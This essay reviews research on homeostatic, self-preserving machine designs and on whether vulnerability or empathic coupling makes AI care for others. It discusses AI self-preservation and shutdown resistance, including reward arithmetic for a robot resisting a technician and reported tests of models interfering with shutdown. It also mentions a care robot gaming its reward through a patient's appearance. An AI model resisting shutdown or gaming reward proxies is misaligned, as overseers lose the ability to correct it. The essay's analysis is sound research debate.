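Man and Damasio (2019), in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, object that researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but leave open whose goals they are. They think an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should put self-preservation above its other goals, as living things do. They propose building such machines with soft robotics, which uses flexible materials. A process resembling homeostasis might then give a machine something like feelings, and with them a reason to care about what it does.

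A machine that cares about itself won't necessarily care about others. SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019), a blog post on Man and Damasio's proposal, objects that AI had seemed less worrying because it lacked a survival instinct, and that giving it one could make it dangerous. Man and Damasio's answer, as the post summarizes it, is to give the machine empathy too. *Preventing antisocial robots* (Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, 2023), which Man and Damasio co-wrote, makes empathy a requirement. It warns that machines that recognize feelings without sharing them will tend toward sociopathic behavior, and concludes that an empathic AI has to be vulnerable itself.

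*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* tries to derive care from self-preservation. A mortal agent benefits from keeping its options open, so it seeks empowerment, the ability to influence what happens next. Other agents can increase or reduce its options. If the warehouse robot can reach 8 states on its own and 16 when a second robot clears the aisles, the second robot adds one bit to its empowerment, which gives it a reason to keep that robot running. An agent that often relies on others may come to model them as extensions of itself. The paper also predicts that a mortal agent will be cautious about irreversible actions, such as breaking a glass jar, because they permanently remove options.

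The weak point is that this gives the agent a reason to look after others only while they are useful. If the second robot starts blocking the charger, the same calculation favors getting rid of it. The paper replies that hurting others usually backfires over a long time horizon, because cooperating agents can reach far more states than rivals can. That seems plausible among agents of similar strength, but it is less convincing for an agent so capable that people add almost nothing to its options.

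*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* also cites a simulation of an agent with a pet. The agent sought variety in its own future actions and states, and it gave up some freedom of action to let the pet move around more, although nobody had told it to help. But this happened when the program included the pet's states in the agent's representation, so the pet's movements presumably counted toward the variety the agent sought. If so, the designers had already defined the agent's self to include the pet.

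### When a simulated agent helps its partner

In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested directly whether homeostatic agents help each other. They based their first setup on an experiment in which one of two capuchin monkeys had food and could share it through a mesh. In the simulation, each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10 percent chance of turning low at each step, and low energy stays low until the agent eats. Only one agent, the "possessor", can act, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. The run ends for both agents if either has low energy for ten steps in a row, and otherwise after 2,000 steps.

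The possessor's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low, and its reward is the fall in drive. The researchers compared four versions:

| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive counts toward its own | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes, at half weight | Passes food often, whether or not the partner needs it |
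| Full empathy | Yes | Yes, at half weight | Passes food mainly when the partner needs it |

An agent holding food let its partner starve when it could only observe the partner's need. When its own drive included the partner's need, it kept both agents alive, and it shared more selectively if it could also observe that need. With this coupling, passing food to a partner with low energy lowers the agent's drive by about 1.5 (half of 2.9). Without it, passing food doesn't lower the agent's drive, and the agent runs a 10 percent risk that its own energy will drop because it didn't eat.

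Yoshida and Man found the same pattern in two larger worlds. In one, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a row of five squares and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the other, both agents could move freely unless their energy fell very low, which random accidents sometimes caused. Coupled agents learned to bring food to an immobilized partner, but uncoupled agents didn't, even when they could see the partner's energy level.

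Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, then removed direct access to the partner's energy. Instead, each agent displayed an "expression" of five numbers, which a fixed network computed from its energy. The possessor learned to work out its own energy from its own expression and used what it had learned to estimate its partner's. In the row of five squares, runs lasted about 2,100 steps on average with affective empathy and 2,600 to 2,800 with full empathy. With cognitive empathy they lasted about 350, close to the 333 steps an unfed partner takes to starve from its set point.

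The method works because both agents turn energy into expressions the same way. A robot's low battery doesn't look like a person's hunger, so a robot that learned only from itself would have little basis for reading people's expressions. Coupling a robot's reward to another's expression also brings back the problem of the tampered battery gauge. A care robot rewarded for how well a patient looks could get that reward by improving the patient's appearance without improving their health. The simulation avoided this problem because the possessor could change its partner's expression only by feeding it.

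These simulations are good evidence that seeing another agent's need isn't enough to make an agent help, but weaker evidence that vulnerability leads to care. Yoshida and Man define vulnerability as a loop in which a failing body gets worse at looking after itself, and only the world with free movement had such a loop. The helping was caused by a term that the researchers added to the reward to couple the agents' drives. Agents helped in all three worlds with this term and in none without it.

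The claim that helping requires coupling may also depend on the reward formula. The uncoupled possessor's own run ended when its partner starved, but the formula gave it no incentive to prevent this. A possessor that eats at every step keeps its drive constant and earns 0 per step, the same as it would get after the run ended. If the researchers had counted the end of a run as a drive of 10, the possessor would have had a strong reason to feed its partner without any empathy. An unfed partner lasts about 20 steps, so with the discount factor of 0.99, letting it starve would lose the possessor about 8 points. Passing food would reduce its expected return by 0.003 points, since it can eat again one step later. This help would be instrumental, and it would end as soon as the possessor could survive alone.

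### Interests of its own

According to Fortune, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that building machines that are much smarter than people and have their own preservation goals would be like creating a competitor to humanity. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways an AI could acquire such a goal. The main one is that an AI could come to preserve itself because staying in operation helps it achieve almost any other goal. The other is that well-intentioned people could give an AI this goal because they want to interact with something more like a human. Man and Damasio's proposal resembles the second, although they also expect it to make machines work better in unfamiliar surroundings.

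Bengio also doubts that resembling humans makes a machine trustworthy. Gilbert + Tobin's *Addressing the existential risks of AI* quotes him pointing out that people deceive and act immorally to advance their own interests, and asking whether machines with human-like agency would do the same. This is a strong point against the argument from vulnerability, because humans harm each other even though they are all mortal, need the same things and can read one another's faces.

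Yoshida and Man's formula explicitly gives priority to the possessor's own needs. When both agents have low energy, eating lowers the possessor's drive by 2.9 and passing food lowers it by only 1.5, so it eats. This did no harm in the simulation because food never ran out and the possessor could feed its partner one step later. The experiments did not test a case in which the possessor had to choose which of the two would starve.

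The half weight would matter more if a person wanted to switch the machine off. The robot that counted every end of a run as a drive of 10 would lose up to 8.3 points to keep the technician away. If it also counted the technician's drive at half weight, it would give way only if the shutdown reduced the technician's drive by more than 16.6 points. A higher weight would help when the robot can detect distress, but a calm technician who has noticed a software fault may have good reason to shut the robot down and show no distress.

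*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* concedes that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. It argues, however, that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may be easier to correct because it shares people's priorities. There is little evidence yet for either claim. The argument also assumes that the choice is between agents with a stake in the world and agents without one. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio (2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it, and could monitor other systems that do act.

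A warehouse robot can't be a Scientist AI, because it has to move parcels. But a designer who can write a person's needs into the robot's reward might ask why the robot's own needs have to be there too. Yoshida and Man didn't test a case where the agent holding the food cared only about its partner. In their first simulated world, such an agent would pass food at every step and starve after about 20 steps on average. A helper therefore needs some concern for itself, but it can keep itself fed without ranking self-preservation above its other goals.

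### Numbers and precarious bodies

Everyone in the disagreement so far assumes that a machine with a set point has a need. Ezequiel Di Paolo, a cognitive scientist who works on the *enactive approach*, thinks a machine would need much more than a set point to care about its survival. The approach grew out of work by the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who described a living cell as a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts, including the membrane around it. The cell has to let in food without dissolving into its surroundings, so it must constantly regulate what passes through the membrane. Things are good or bad for the cell because it would fall apart if it stopped maintaining itself.

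In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Di Paolo says that a machine would care about its survival only if it had a *precarious* body. The body could have any shape, but its parts would have to depend on one another and on exchanges with the outside, with none of this guaranteed. A language model has no such body, because what it writes doesn't affect whether it continues to exist.

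A researcher could reverse the sign of the reward in a simulated homeostatic agent and train it to starve itself. The program would run just as well, so the "need" was part of the reward, not the program. A cell could not survive the same change. The warehouse robot is an intermediate case. With the sign reversed, it would drain its battery and stop, but its motors and trained network would still be there when somebody recharged it.

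In *Toward Spinozist Robotics*, Iizuka and Di Paolo (2007) simulated a robot that could drive to either of two lights. Its neural network had two homeostatic regions, or regions of stable activity, one for each light. When activity left these regions, the network's connections changed until it returned, much as Ashby's homeostat stepped through new settings. The robot developed lasting preferences, which it switched about 1.2 times per 100 pairs of lights, or 0.25 times when the lights always appeared in the same positions relative to its body. If the researchers removed the light it was heading for, it usually ignored the other one, although they had selected it for approaching any single light.

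Iizuka and Di Paolo take this to show that a preference can arise from the interaction of the network, the body and the surroundings, without being stored as a variable in the agent. Yet they call the robot's autonomy severely limited, because they imposed the two regions themselves. A more autonomous agent would produce its own stable regions through its activity. By this standard, an agent whose designer chose its set point has no goals of its own.

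This view is hard to test. Di Paolo imagines a robot whose skills fade when it doesn't use them and which overheats when it does, so it has to balance the two. A programmer could simulate this today, but the fading skills and the heat would again be numbers in a program. If the simulation counts, stored numbers can be needs when they are connected in the right way; otherwise, only a physical machine could test the view. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment* offers a way around this problem by treating embodiment as a matter of degree. An agent is more embodied if low energy blurs its sensors, wear weakens its joints or damage changes its network. Man and colleagues tried to move in this direction with their self-adjusting classifier.

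Another objection is that safety depends on what a machine does, whether or not it cares. The Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told Quanta Magazine that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can set itself subgoals will realize it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied that human intelligence doesn't work like this, since somebody who goes to fetch a coffee doesn't first gather resources and make sure that nobody can stop them. But that person has many other goals and a strong sense of what a coffee is worth, which is close to what Pihlakas wants to build into machines. Mitchell's example therefore doesn't show that a machine without these limits would behave as people do.

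The essay in Quanta Magazine sides with Di Paolo and concludes that people have no reason to fear an AI developing a will to live, unless they tell it to develop one. This goes too far, because models can interfere with shutdown even if Di Paolo is right that they have no will to live. In Palisade Research's tests, models did so to finish math problems, some of them after an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

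Di Paolo's view is also less reassuring about the machines that Man and Damasio want to build. He expects a truly autonomous robot to put its own existence ahead of its owner's goals. It would ask whether a task could wait until tomorrow if it was getting hot, and it would refuse a trip to Mars as too risky. Such a robot might be too stubborn to be useful, and it would have a more direct reason to resist shutdown than any system in the experiments so far.

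### What each view predicts

Proponents and critics disagree about cases that researchers could test. In one such case, a capable robot at its set point can hoard spare batteries with little effort, and a technician then comes to switch it off permanently.

| View | Spare batteries | Technician | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pihlakas | Takes few or none | Lets the technician proceed | Robots at their set points that keep hoarding |
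| Man and Damasio, with empathy | Takes some, but leaves enough for others | Gives way if the technician's need is great enough | Coupled robots that let a partner starve when food is short |
| Bengio | Takes them | Resists if it can, and more effectively as it becomes more capable | Very capable agents with preservation goals that reliably allow shutdown |
| Di Paolo, robot with a stored set point | Does what its training rewarded | Does what its training rewarded | Self-protection that neither the reward nor another goal can explain |
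| Di Paolo, robot with a precarious body | Takes them if its body needs them | Resists or bargains | A precarious robot that doesn't care whether it continues |

Yoshida and Man's world with free movement would be a convenient place to start. Researchers could let the agents store food, then cut the supply until there was enough for only one. When both are equally hungry, a coupled agent with a half weight should keep the food, and at some higher weight it should start giving it away. Adding an operator who can end the run would show whether the weight that makes an agent give away its food also makes it accept being switched off.
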